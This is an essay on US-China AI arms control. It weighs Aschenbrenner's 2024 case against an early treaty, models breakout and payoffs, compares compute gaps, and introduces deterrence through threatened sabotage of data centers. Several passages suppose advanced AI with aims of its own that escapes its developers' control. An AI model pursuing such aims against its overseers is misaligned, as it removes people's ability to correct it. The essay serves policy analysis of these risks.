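# The 2024 Situational Awareness Case Against AI Arms Control with China, and the Alternatives Proposed Since

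## Arms control, technological leads and the time needed for alignment

In 1961, during the Cold War, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), applies their definition to artificial intelligence. Under AI arms control, the United States and China would each limit how capable their systems become, or how fast, on condition that the other does the same. The main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that no such treaty would hold until the United States and its allies had a healthy lead, closer to two years than to two months. Others have since proposed routes to stability that do not depend on such a lead, and in 2026 the two governments began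 official talks on AI.

Enemies can cooperate when some of their interests coincide. Neither Cold War power wanted a nuclear war, and the two agreed to limit their strategic arms. Outside the military, Gan also cites the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Paris Agreement on emissions. All of these agreements relied on terms that the parties could check. Older political science research cited by Gan found that rivals cooperate more easily when they share a large stake and few players are involved. A pause between two AI powers would meet both conditions.

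Arms control agreements are nonetheless rare. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attributed this in 2020 to the risks of transparency, since a state that proves its compliance has to reveal things an enemy could use against it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI sits in a "dead zone" where this problem is especially severe. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, whereas an AI data center can serve an army and a bank with much the same software, and inspectors thorough enough to tell the difference would see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose something less than a treaty, a cartel of leading states and companies that enforces standards to make military AI recognizable. This might help with weapons, but it would do little about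 a general-purpose system that becomes dangerous before anyone puts it to military use.

### Breakout and decisive advantage

The main recurring problem in arms control is breakout, in which one party secretly or suddenly breaks the agreement to gain an advantage before the others can respond. Whether this works depends on the response window, which is how long the others have after the breakout before a response would come too late. A country has little reason to build a hidden missile factory if inspectors would find it years before its output changed the military balance. But if the window is shorter than the time a government needs to notice the breakout, decide what to do and act, any party that keeps to the agreement is exposed.

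The feared AI breakout begins when two countries agree to stop training stronger systems and one secretly restarts. Its AI systems already do most of its AI research, so each improvement speeds up the next, a process usually called an intelligence explosion. Within months the country has superintelligence and a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. The other country finds out too late to respond. Because either government can foresee this, fear of a breakout can cause an agreement to collapse even when both sides have kept to it.

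James Fearon disputes the last step. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that advanced AI will provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defense against its missiles. The attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and systems with no network connection. If Fearon is right, a country that achieved a breakout could still gain great wealth and conventional strength but could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so the temptation is smaller than the sequence suggests. But Karl Mueller argues in his chapter that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its missiles are about to become useless has the same motive to race or attack as one that is correct.

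### Why alignment makes time valuable

Unlike missiles, advanced AI systems might have aims of their own, which gives two rivals a reason to slow down even if they trust each other completely. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Current methods are imperfect, and human review of a system's work, one of the main checks, gets weaker as the work becomes too advanced for people to follow. Developing better methods takes experiments, some of which require a fairly advanced system, and the results are most useful if they arrive before the next system does.

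A race shortens the time developers spend at each level of AI capability. It also uses up compute (the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI) that could go to safety research, because capability research and paying customers draw on the same supply. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. It takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it makes the second half of that progress in roughly the last three months. Safety knowledge builds up at a steady monthly rate, so the lab gains only about a sixth of the 18 months' safety knowledge in that final period, to which Gan assigns three quarters of the danger.

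These are inputs to a scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The underlying point depends only on the assumption that progress accelerates, so that the most dangerous part passes fastest. In the model, waiting also adds some risk each month, because systems at the halted level stay in use.

Competition can also change how carefully people use the time they have. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in the 2025 collection that companies already cut corners on safety and security under commercial pressure, and that the consequences will grow from flawed products to catastrophic failures as the systems improve. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of speed. She sees danger in a long, ambiguous period before general-purpose AI arrives, when states misjudge one another, and argues that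 a faster and more open race could shorten it. Her argument concerns war through miscalculation and doesn't help with alignment, since a faster race also leaves less time for safety work. It also depends on competitors being open with each other, which competition may well discourage.

### Three kinds of time

Proposals for stability between the United States and China differ a good deal in where they would find this time.

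One way to gain time for alignment is to use up part of a technological lead. The leading country slows down, or moves compute from capability research to alignment, and speeds up again when the follower gets close. It needs no other country's consent to do this. But the follower keeps going at full speed and takes no extra care, so the leader must either finish first and use its position to keep others safe, or share what it has learned and hope that others apply it.

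An agreement can impose a delay on everyone. Neither side loses ground during the delay, so it could last for years, whereas a lead offers months, and researchers in both countries can use the time to work on alignment. The delay depends on each party being able to verify that the others comply. It ends when one party believes it can get away with a breakout, or fears that the other can. A treaty to halt superintelligence or a verified slowdown would create this kind of delay. Limits that companies agree among themselves work the same way, but they restrain only the companies that join.

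Deterrence delays a state's bid for AI dominance only while that state expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The delay requires no signed agreement, but nobody can say how long it will last. Mueller's chapter lists measures that make an attack on AI facilities look unlikely to succeed: hardening them, hiding them, and building them to recover quickly. Any state that did these things well enough could go ahead with its bid, perhaps without the others noticing.

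In practice the categories overlap. An agreed pause also depends on a threat, since each party expects the other to resume development if it discovers cheating. A country with a lead has more time to carry out that threat.

### Why a six-month lead may not buy six months

A lead is the number of months since the leader had the ability that the follower has now, so it describes the past. Suppose American labs reach some level of ability in January and Chinese labs reach it in July, a lead of six months. If the Americans stop in July to work on alignment, the time they have is China's catch-up time, which is how long Chinese labs need to get from that level to the point where the Americans stopped.

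If the Chinese labs now move as fast as the American ones did between January and July, they will catch up in six months. If they move twice as fast, because they know which methods work and have bought more chips, they will take three. If they steal the American model, it could take days. Catching up can also take longer than six months, because a follower that makes most of its progress by copying has less and less to copy once the leader stops advancing. Gan calculates that such a follower would take 12 months to close a six-month gap, or 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader.

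A cautious leader also cannot pause for the whole catch-up time. If China would need three months to close a six-month American lead, and the US government wants to resume development while China still needs two months to catch up, the pause allows only one month of safety work.

### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

Most public measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is a rough measure of the gap between the two countries.

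*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

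The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It has grown by one day per day since, to 93 days, and will keep growing until the next strong Chinese release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had announced the model on October 24 and offered it through its own apps before releasing the weights. The gap is 53 days if measured to the announcement. A longer average is probably a better guide than any single date. On the general capability index of the research organization Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026.

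The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more directly to military planners. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open model of October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. British and American government testers also found a large gap. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in July, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Moonshot deliberately reduced the ability of its later model, K3.1 Pro, to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so tests of the public version may understate what the company could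 build.

Estimates of the gap in general ability also depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, which is a reason to take the larger figure seriously. Dan Wang's estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution, is six to nine months.

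The measured gaps concern models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In a breakout, the lead would depend on the best model inside each country's labs. If American companies hold a new model for four months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for two, the real lead is two months longer than the public one. If Chinese companies hold theirs longer than American companies do, the real lead is shorter than the public one. An outside observer cannot tell which is the case, and a foreign government may not be able to either.

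Test scores also leave out chips, which affect how fast each country can advance. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese production will not close that gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is on course to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as its American competitor Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, calculate from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

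Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, which matters more than a few months of research. Once AI systems do the research, a country with more chips can run more researchers and experiments at once, so it could slow down and still recover even if its lead were small. That fits Gan's result that a follower with the leader's compute catches up in well under half the time. The argument also assumes that American chips are all used toward one end. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. If four competing American companies split a nine-to-one advantage evenly, each would have little more than twice the compute of a single Chinese project.

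## The 2024 Situational Awareness argument against an early treaty

Leopold Aschenbrenner rejected the idea of an early safety treaty with China in one paragraph of Situational Awareness, his June 2024 essay series. In the rest of the chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", he argued that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, that a lead of a few months might be enough to secure it, and that China can compete. He also argued that any government worried enough about AI to want a safety treaty would understand what it could gain by winning. Each party would have a strong motive to break the treaty and would fear that the other was about to, so he wrote that hoping for one "seems fanciful".

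He limits this claim to a tight race and to the early phase around superintelligence. Once the United States has clearly won, he wants an agreement with China and expects China to accept it.

### How a few months could be decisive

The chapter's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological advantage at 20 to 30 years. He then supposes that billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, the same gap as in the Gulf War.

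The same arithmetic gives a much weaker result for short leads. Six months at ten times the normal speed is worth five years of ordinary progress, a gap common among modern armies, and two months is worth less than two years. For a lead of months to be decisive, progress would have to be much faster. Aschenbrenner separately argues that during an intelligence explosion, a few months might separate systems of roughly human ability from systems far beyond it. The first superintelligences might then win before anyone had built new weapons in quantity, for instance by hacking a rival's forces to shut them down or by threatening its leaders with small drones. He calls this plausible, and in the next chapter of Situational Awareness, *IV. The Project*, he again describes a lead of months as "potentially decisive".

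His case against a treaty depends on a secret project producing a decisive advantage within months. If it took two years, the other party would have much of that time to discover the project and respond. If it took four months, the chance to respond might pass while a government was still debating the evidence. So someone who expects a slower pace can fully accept the Gulf War comparison and still think that a treaty could hold.

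A decisive advantage also has to survive nuclear retaliation. Situational Awareness predicts that superintelligence could find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage nuclear forces with mouse-sized drones, and build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. James Fearon doubts this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, gives his doubts some support. It argues that even a physical attack on a whole arsenal would probably leave some warheads working, potentially dozens, and that the victim would then be likely to launch them.

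The chapter's least defended step is the one from seeing the danger to seeing the prize. A government has to take AI very seriously before it will sign away the right to develop it, but there is more than one way to take AI seriously. A government might believe that superintelligence will be powerful and that its own engineers can control it, in which case the prize is enormous. Or it might believe that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, in which case the winner of the race gains nothing and a cheater endangers itself along with everyone else. Two governments that doubted they could control superintelligence would have good prospects for a treaty.

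Richard Hanania, a political commentator, argues that whether to race depends on whether developers can solve alignment while moving quickly and whether China will make a serious effort. He places Aschenbrenner among those who answer yes to both, which makes racing look sensible. If alignment is too hard to solve at speed and China is not trying, the United States can slow down by itself. If alignment is too hard and China is trying, Hanania thinks the United States has to consider an arrangement with Beijing, because winning the race might doom everyone anyway. Aschenbrenner's case for racing China therefore depends heavily on his view of alignment.

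### Warheads, battleships and emissions

A note to the chapter explains that an arms control agreement is unstable if a small violation can give one side a large advantage. Nuclear strategists of the 1950s took the word "stable" from physics, where a stable equilibrium returns to rest after a small push. Situational Awareness describes the arms control of the 1980s as stable because the United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts but kept thousands of warheads. If each side has 5,000 and one secretly builds 200 more, the other can still retaliate with thousands, so the cheater gains almost nothing. If both have disarmed to zero, the same 200 warheads give the cheater a monopoly. Aschenbrenner argues that rapid technological change has the same effect as disarmament to very low levels, because a crash program can leave the other parties far behind.

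The comparison fits an AI pause fairly well. Two countries that have both stopped short of superintelligence are like two countries with no warheads, because if one cheated and built a superintelligence, the other would have none to counter it. They still have their nuclear weapons, though, and a cheater would have to overcome those before it could dictate terms.

The same note cites the arms limits that followed the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, as cases in which disarmament made matters worse. These examples give his argument less support. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany to an army of 100,000 men, a small navy without first-rank battleships and no air force, according to Time. The victors also committed to disarm but took no immediate steps to do so. Germany abandoned the limits in the 1930s. Because the winners dictated the terms at Versailles, the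 treaty is a closer match for the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China after an American victory than for a treaty between rivals who are still roughly level.

The 1922 naval treaty, an agreement among rivals, stopped the construction of large warships, sent some half-built ships to be scrapped and banned new fortifications on certain Pacific islands (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons*). Japan cheated by building ships slightly larger than the treaty allowed, relying on secrecy and the absence of verification, according to the defense publication 19FortyFive. But Japan made its final break openly, when its delegates walked out of a London conference on January 15, 1936, after months of signals that they would. American and British leaders were not alarmed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the episode, because they were convinced they could win any arms race that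 followed.

Naval limits lasted nearly 15 years with almost no verification, and then ended openly. Battleships took years to build, and a fleet slightly over the limit was not enough to conquer anyone, so other countries had plenty of time to react to small violations. This history supports Aschenbrenner's idea that agreements depend on how much an undetected cheater can gain before the rest react, but it gives no example of the sudden collapse he fears.

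Costlow concludes instead that arms control usually ratifies decisions states have already made. If he is right, a treaty on superintelligence would come only after both governments had separately decided that they did not want to build it yet. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who studied successful and failed attempts to control weapons, also emphasize what states want. In their account, the outcome depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seems, and on whether political conditions make cooperation feasible. Superintelligence is extreme on both sides of the comparison, since it could exceed any earlier weapon in military value and in harm to the country that built it.

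Aschenbrenner's last analogy, made in brackets, is to climate treaties, which he thinks have gone badly even though climate is a much easier problem. Climate is easier in that a country that cheats on its emissions does not gain the power to subdue the others. But nearly every country emits greenhouse gases and has a reason to let the rest pay for the cuts, which makes climate harder than AI, where only two countries are near the front. The poor results of climate agreements are therefore weak evidence about a treaty between two parties who would each suffer directly from the other's violation.

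### Two years of lead and a deal after victory

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes instead that a coalition of democracies keep what he calls a healthy lead, "say 2 years", and use part of it for safety. The leader could delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that the systems are under control, or keep going and put a large fraction of its compute into alignment research. A six-month delay would reduce a 24-month lead to 18 months, but it would put the United States four months behind if its lead were only two months and China kept up its pace. He concludes that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race through the intelligence explosion without stopping.

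His forecast for the intelligence explosion helps explain the two-year figure. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, another writer's condensed version of the essays, gives the forecast as AI that can do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later. A country 24 months ahead could delay for six months during that year-long transition and still finish before its rival started, so it would not have to choose between safety and victory. But China could catch up in much less than 24 months, especially if it stole American work.

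In this argument, Aschenbrenner worries most about theft. If Chinese spies copied an automated AI researcher, China could begin its own intelligence explosion at once, and American caution would achieve little. He therefore wants very strict security at the labs. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essays, Dubach reports that Aschenbrenner compares this to the security around the B-21 bomber and expects the US government to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028. A national project would also settle who decides when to slow down. If several companies were competing for customers, none of them might feel free to pause at any point, even with a two-year national lead.

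Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China and other adversaries would accept safety norms and a ban on proliferation. He compares this to the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and backed the arrangement with its own military power. He calls it the only path that has been shown to work.

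The nuclear history does not fit this description very well. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not secure such a regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal and was helping to sponsor the treaty. Cameron, in *What History Can Teach*, describes Cold War arms control as one of the tools the two superpowers used to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. On that reading, two rivals that could destroy each other found a shared interest in stopping everyone else from challenging them. The precedent supports a joint regime run by Washington and Beijing at least as well as it supports one that Washington imposes after winning.

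A country that can destroy another's army may still be unable to make it follow rules. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to get the political outcomes it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than any of its opponents. The second Iraq war complicates the Gulf War example, since the United States still had its technological advantage but the result was very different. However, enforcing a ban on advanced AI should be easier than remaking a government, because data centers are large and few, and stopping them does not require winning over the population.

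### The race as a self-defeating project

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the most direct reply to Aschenbrenner, argues from his own assumptions. It grants that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to the first state that has it, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. The case for racing needs both assumptions, because the first gives a state a reason to race and the second gives it an opponent. The paper then considers what would happen to a state that started a superintelligence project under these assumptions.

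Rivals would see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to their existence. Their security depends on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and a superintelligence that took this ability away would leave them at the winner's mercy. A rational rival might well attack the data centers and chip factories first, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which the project would escape this danger. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it needs so much construction and electricity. Or the rivals might expect to win, but that requires a close race, in which the project would not have the spare time that a lead is supposed to provide.

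Security at the labs poses a similar problem. If rivals can steal the labs' work, they keep pace and the United States loses its lead. Aschenbrenner's proposed lockdown would prevent that theft, but it would also give rivals more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that the race's own premise increases the risk. A system that can defeat the armies of the great powers can also defeat the country that built it. A decisive advantage also requires very fast progress, because otherwise other states would keep up or intervene early. Very fast progress leaves the least time to find out whether methods of control still work. Aschenbrenner agrees that the intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, and he wants the lead for that reason. He disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about whether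 any state could have such a lead without provoking an attack.

Their third danger is that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup far easier. The reason for beating China is to protect liberal democracy, so a project that ended democracy at home would fail even if it beat China. This is a serious objection to a secret national project, but a weaker argument that states will cooperate, because an official who expected to be among those few people might not mind.

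### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is too tempting sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The following game uses their numbers, with the American payoff first in each pair.

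| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it races. China faces the same choice. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both holding back and both racing, and both countries prefer the first.

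Changing a single number for each country produces a prisoner's dilemma. Let the payoff for racing alone rise from 2 to 12.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States does better by racing in both columns. It gets 12 instead of 10 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China has the same incentive, so both race and get 1 each, although each could have had 10 if both had held back.

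The two games differ only in how good it is to win alone. Suppose a clean victory, with no war and a superintelligence that stays under control, is worth 20, and anything else is worth nothing. A government is in the prisoner's dilemma if it puts its chance of a clean victory above 50 percent, and in the trust dilemma if it puts it below that. For example, a government that gives itself a 60 percent chance expects 12 from racing alone, so it is in the prisoner's dilemma, while one that gives itself a 10 percent chance expects 2, so it is in the trust dilemma.

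Whether a government keeps to a treaty also depends on how much it wants to dominate others. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival, so that winning is worth little more than being safe. If a clean victory is worth only 10, the same as mutual restraint, any risk of disaster makes racing alone the worse choice. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know what the Chinese leadership intends, but he plans for the possibility that it wants much more than survival. A leadership that valued victory at 20 would keep to the treaty only if it thought its chance of a clean win was below half.

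Even in a trust dilemma, a treaty can fail because the parties don't trust each other enough. With the payoffs in the first table, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China is also holding back is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude from this kind of reasoning that a treaty could work even if verification were far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, the United States needs to be more than 50 percent sure that China is holding back. If a race between the two is also worth 5 instead of 1, because the United States expects to win, the threshold rises to about 83 percent. So their result depends on their view that all forms of racing are nearly as bad as losing.

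They give an example of their own in which a rational government races. The United States believes there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers equally bad. Racing carries the smaller risk, so it races. Either of two changes would reverse the decision. Inspections could lower the 20 percent to 5, or the United States could take into account the risk that racing starts a war. If it put that risk at 15 percent, independent of the risk of losing control, the total risk from racing would be 23.5 percent and holding back would be safer.

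The best defense of Aschenbrenner is that his argument doesn't require a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that the danger lies in the incentive to race and in the fear that others will act on it, and that fear in even one government is enough to make cooperation fail in a trust dilemma. A Chinese leader who is confident about alignment may privately face a prisoner's dilemma while the American president faces a trust dilemma, and neither can see what the other believes. Those beliefs can also change, since a laboratory result that made alignment look easier would raise the value of winning alone, and could do so in one country before the other heard of it.

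Katzke and Futerman say that rational states would have no reason to cheat once each knew that the other was rational. That is a demanding assumption for governments that have to judge the odds of a technology nobody has built. Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence projects would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI work because they would need the largest data centers. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the compute needed.

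Aschenbrenner's argument overlooks how much detection can deter cheating, even when the temptation is real. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that a cheater who is discovered in time gets 1, because the other country starts racing too. Cheating then has a lower expected payoff than the 10 from mutual restraint if the chance of timely discovery is above 2 in 11, or about 18 percent. This threshold also comes from invented payoffs, and it would rise to about 91 percent if victory were worth 100 instead of 12. A treaty could still work despite the temptation to cheat, but that depends on whether the parties can discover a breakout inside the response window.

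### Would a losing rival bargain or attack?

Aschenbrenner expects China to accept his deal because it will know that it cannot win. But in a note to the same chapter of Situational Awareness, he predicts that everyone behind in the race will have a big incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters during a limited period before the leader pulls away for good. He wants to offer the deal in that same period, partly to avoid last-ditch sabotage, and he assumes that the offer will be good enough to prevent it.

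China's decision would depend on whether it believed the American promise. Suppose keeping its independence is worth 10 to China and being at America's mercy is worth 0. Suppose also that an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the American project, and that China would value its position after a successful attack at 6. The attack is then worth 3, so China should take the deal if it thinks the United States is more than 30 percent likely to keep its word. If the attack has a 90 percent chance of success, it is worth 5.4, and the threshold rises to 54 percent.

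But nothing would hold the United States to its promise once it had superintelligence and China did not, because China could not punish it for breaking the deal. Aschenbrenner himself writes that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it. He has dictators in mind, but a Chinese official would probably think the same of Washington. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman cite as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry.

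They also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The designers attributed this to the lack of an earlier treaty guaranteeing other states' autonomy, which meant that a state using a radically powerful AI could look like an existential threat to any state not allied with it. A war game shows what its players thought was reasonable and does not predict what governments would do. Still, this one suggests that a promise of noninterference would do more good if the United States made it years in advance and gave other states some means of enforcing it. Aschenbrenner's objection to early treaties concerns limits on development, so it does not obviously rule out such a promise.

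Fear of retaliation may ultimately keep a losing country from attacking. Dubach reports that Aschenbrenner wants nuclear deterrence to cover American data centers. A Chinese leader would then have to weigh a possible loss of independence in a year or two against a possible nuclear war today, and many leaders would wait. They might also hope that the American project would fail. Mateusz thinks even a country that expects to win could have enough incentive to strike first, to bring its chance of losing as close to zero as possible. That seems less likely between nuclear powers, because the strike might bring about the destruction it was meant to prevent.

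But the plan also has trouble if nuclear deterrence keeps working. If Chinese missiles would survive an American superintelligence, China does not face certain defeat, so it has less reason to attack but also less reason to accept whatever terms the United States offers. Mateusz writes that if both countries raced for a decisive advantage that turned out to be unattainable, the result might be a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars and more destructive weapons on both sides. Aschenbrenner's deal works only in the fairly narrow range where the American lead is large enough to make China give in but not so threatening that China prefers to fight.

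### How the 2024 premises about China have held up

In 2024, *Situational Awareness* described Chinese models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. Yi-Large, a leading Chinese model, had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Aschenbrenner warned against complacency and predicted that China could become a serious competitor. That prediction has held, and *How Did Leopold Do*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his record, agrees that Chinese companies look much more competitive than they did when he wrote.

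Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. *How Did Leopold Do* counts distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, as partly supporting his prediction about theft. But distillation does not require spies, and it gives a company a cheaper copy of abilities already released by someone else. It would be less useful in the scenario he feared most, where the leading American system stays inside the lab and China needs the system itself.

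Situational Awareness has so far been wrong about China's ability to build AI data centers. It predicted that Chinese factories could probably make adequate AI chips at large scale within a few years, and that power would limit the largest projects more than chips would. China seemed well placed because it had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire United States has. Chips have been the tighter constraint, and China remains far behind in both making and acquiring them. The prediction may still prove right, since it concerned trillion-dollar data centers that were some years away in 2024.

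The most important premise for a treaty is that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" and mount an all-out effort. *How Did Leopold Do* finds little or no evidence of such an effort. It reports the impression, without full figures, that funding for Chinese AI is tiny compared with American funding and that state support has not been a big deal. The Chinese government has even discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently because it cares more about building up Huawei than reaching advanced AI soon. Mateusz judged in early 2025 that the party treated AI as one major priority among many and was mostly interested in particular applications.

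Hanania had expected something like this in 2024. He compared AI with genetic engineering, where some Americans had predicted that China would race ahead without moral scruples. China instead imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who produced the first gene-edited baby, and its rules on reproduction are stricter than American ones. Hanania argued that governments often look at what their peers are doing before they calculate what would make themselves powerful. He therefore warned that if Americans came to treat AI as mainly a matter of national security, China would copy the attitude, and Aschenbrenner's essays might help create the opponent they described. Aschenbrenner acknowledged the problem in a podcast interview and said he hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him.

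The warning became more relevant in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level general AI. Mateusz notes criticism that the commission cited no evidence for its claims about China's intentions, and argues that following its advice could start the race the program was meant to win. The available evidence doesn't show that this has happened, but it doesn't rule out a Chinese effort that outsiders can't see. IAPS expects awareness of the stakes in China to grow greatly in the coming years.

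Aschenbrenner has been right so far that no treaty would come early. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and saw little sign of an agreement to limit them. The two governments have since begun official talks. But Aschenbrenner argued that a treaty would be unstable, and nobody can test that without one. If the Chinese leadership is not yet pursuing superintelligence, it has less reason to break an agreement than he assumed, but also less reason to want one.

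Situational Awareness proposes a plan that is weaker than its objection to a treaty. The plan to slow down for six months and then negotiate from strength depended on a lead of about two years, but public measurements put the gap at only about three to ten months. A six-month delay would therefore use up most or all of the lead, unless the American advantage in compute kept China from closing the gap at its present speed.

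## Mutual assured AI malfunction: deterrence by threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for the United States and China to restrain each other without a treaty or a large lead on either side. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states refrain from a bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. Aschenbrenner had treated attacks on the leader's computing clusters as a hazard during one short period before victory. Under MAIM, both countries would stay exposed to such attacks for as long as the arrangement lasted.

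The proposal starts from the premise that a state that builds superintelligence alone will gain a decisive advantage over its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and will endanger everyone, including its allies, if it loses control. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project without knowing whether alignment is solvable. For example, a Chinese leader would want to interfere with an American project whether they trusted its engineers completely or thought them reckless.

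Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. Like Aschenbrenner, they think full automation could make a lead of a few months decisive, so neither government would be reassured by a small gap between American and Chinese models.

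### From espionage to strikes on data centers

A government that feared a rival's project would start with espionage, to learn what the project was doing and how far along it was. It could then escalate to covert sabotage that degrades training runs, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published David Abecassis's critique *Refining MAIM* in 2025. Abecassis argues for escalating one step at a time because each step gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker, who cannot know in advance which methods will work, whether it needs a harsher one.

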